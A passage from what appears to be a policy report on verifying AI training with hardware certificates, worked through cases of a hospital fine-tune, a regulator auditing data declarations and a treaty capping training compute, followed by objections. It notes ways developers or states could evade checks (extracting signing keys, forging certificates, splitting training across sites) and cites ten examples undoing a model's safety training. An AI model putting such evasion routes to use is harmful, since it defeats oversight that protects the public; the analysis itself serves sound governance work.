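The ratings seem too pessimistic for small jobs. The April paper reserves "requires research and development" for ideas without a working prototype, yet Laminator and PAL\*M have both certified training. It also rates TEEs lower because GPU protection could not then cover several GPUs at once, a limit that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have since removed within a single server. The rating still fits a run across 2,048 hosts. Ansari's estimate of five to ten years is for the whole category, not output certificates specifically. KNOX already signs answers with evidence from the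 GPU at less than 1% overhead, so a determined provider could probably offer output certificates much sooner.

Chips with built-in governance features are an estimated five and a half to eight years away, and Baker and colleagues would not wait for them. They describe six layers of verification, any of which could in principle work alone: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect the three technical layers to remain open to evasion until much more research is done. The three that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group of conspirators.

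Harack, Trager and colleagues give a similar timetable in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would add single-purpose checking devices to existing data centres and build one data centre, verified by both sides, for running confidential checks. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. In the meantime, states would have satellite images and intelligence, which show the broad outline of a rival's computing but not what the chips compute.

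### A hospital buys a fine-tuned model

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that drafts discharge letters. A software company takes an open model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tunes it on letters from three other hospitals and delivers the weights. The buyer wants to know that the company used only those letters, for which the three hospitals had permission.

Today's technology comes closest to being enough in this case. PAL\*M fine-tuned a model of this size on one H100 with 1.4% extra time. If the company rents the machine from an independent cloud provider with current firmware, the certificate is good evidence that the fine-tuning program started from the stated model and read the stated letters. The hospital can hash the weights it receives to check that they match the certificate. If it runs the model on its own computers, it doesn't need output certificates.

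The contract has to supply the rest. Each of the three hospitals should sign the hash of its letters together with a statement about permission. An outside reviewer should confirm that the training program does nothing except train on the data it hashes. The contract should make payment conditional on the certificate and require a new one with every update. Since PAL\*M is a research prototype, the company would also have to turn it into something its engineers can maintain.

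The open model probably has no training certificate, so the data it was trained on would still be unknown. European rules leave the same gap, because a company that modifies a model need only summarise the data it added and name the model it started from. The certificate also can't show that the letters are medically sound. For that, the hospital needs to test the exact version it will use on its own cases. It can't count on regulation to fill that gap soon, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028, and for certain other high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

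### A regulator checks a data declaration

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model publishes a European training summary, and a regulator doubts its list of scraped domains. The check is simple in principle. A measured program reads the raw documents, adds up the text from each domain, and signs the list of totals together with the dataset's root. A chain of certificates connects that root to the finished weights, and the regulator compares the signed list with the published one.

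Today's certificates are not enough for this. Nobody has certified a run on thousands of accelerators, and this developer owns its data centre, so it could extract a signing key. The domain labels are also a weak point because they come from the developer's own web crawler. If the developer used a public crawl, the regulator can compare the files with the published originals. If the crawl was private, the regulator could fetch a sample of pages from the listed sites or web archives and look for the same text.

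A regulator could still start without special hardware. It could require developers to log the dataset's Merkle root and the data order before training, and each checkpoint's hash during training. If a dispute arose, an auditor could then re-run random segments of the training. Those re-runs could miss a small archive of undeclared data. The whistleblower channel is the best protection against that, because people who build a dataset usually know what they put into it.

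The AI Office would need a broader mandate or a cooperative developer, since its present task excludes checking for particular works. It would also need outside help, because the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A unit that size could commission re-runs and read the results but could not audit every provider's pipeline.

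### Two states limit training

In the third case, two rival states agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Each state then claims that nothing it does breaks this limit, and each has the ability and the motive to forge certificates. A certificate from a commercial chip therefore adds very little evidence of compliance by itself.

The treaty would need declared data centres, a register of chips, short-notice inspections, and rules for saving checkpoints. Network taps and a jointly guarded computing site could follow once engineers had built and tested them. Certificates would be the declarations that all these methods test.

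States that want an agreement sooner can choose one that is easier to check. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared AI project, because the members of a joint institution can see what it does with their money and chips. The training limit could start so high that only very large sites could break it, then tighten as the instruments improve. Smaller violations would go undetected at first, and both governments should say so when they sign, because otherwise the first discovery of one could destroy confidence in the whole treaty.

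### Objections

A rule that demands certificates gives power to the few companies whose chips can produce them. Those companies could charge more for the feature, and their home government could withhold it. O'Gara and colleagues see this concentration as an advantage, because regulating a handful of suppliers would cover nearly all advanced AI. But the concentration may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and cites a model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's progress. Drafters can reduce dependence on these companies by publishing technical requirements that any chipmaker can meet and by accepting re-runs as an alternative to certificates.

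Small developers and those who release their weights have a different complaint. Confidential mode would add about 570,000 chip-hours to the example run, raising its bill of almost $9 million by $1.1 million. A smaller run costs proportionately less to protect, but code review and legal advice cost much the same at any size, so they take up more of a small developer's budget. Open models are also one of the few routes to advanced AI for countries without large data centres. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries, and argues that restricting open weights would push users towards channels that nobody monitors.

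O'Gara and colleagues would apply hardware checks only to the few companies at the frontier. That answers the complaint about cost, but it leaves out most fine-tuning. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. Gomes would therefore put the checks in the chips and let the weights circulate freely. This can't work for computers people already own, since a downloaded model will run on a machine that doesn't sign anything. Certificates are better suited to showing how a model was made than to controlling what people do with a copy. A law could exempt developers from certificates if they publish their data and code as well as their weights, because anyone could then re-run parts of the training.

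The third objection is that hardware built to report on AI workloads could also be used to control them. Some proposals combine the two functions, including one in which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. Whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's AI industry, and detailed reports from chips would let a government watch what companies and researchers do. Baker and colleagues would limit the checks to very large amounts of computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. A certificate works without any power to disable the chip, so a law could go further and forbid combining the two functions. It could also let developers keep their certificates until a verifier has a legal reason to ask for them. But no chip can guarantee that future governments will respect these limits.

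Finally, human inspectors might do the job more cheaply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspections as usable today, with no technical obstacles. Unlike a certificate, an evaluator with a desk inside the company can ask why a second cluster is busy, read internal messages and notice that a dataset has an odd name. For most regulators, hiring a few such evaluators would be a better first investment than a certification scheme.

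But an evaluator can't watch 894,000 updates, or tell by looking whether the weights on a server are the ones that passed last month's test. Evaluators also depend on the company for access and may grow reluctant to offend colleagues they see every day. With hashes and certificates, they can check the company's models without relying on anyone's goodwill. An evaluator could start by recording the hashes of all the models the company tests and comparing them with the hashes of those it releases, which requires no new hardware.
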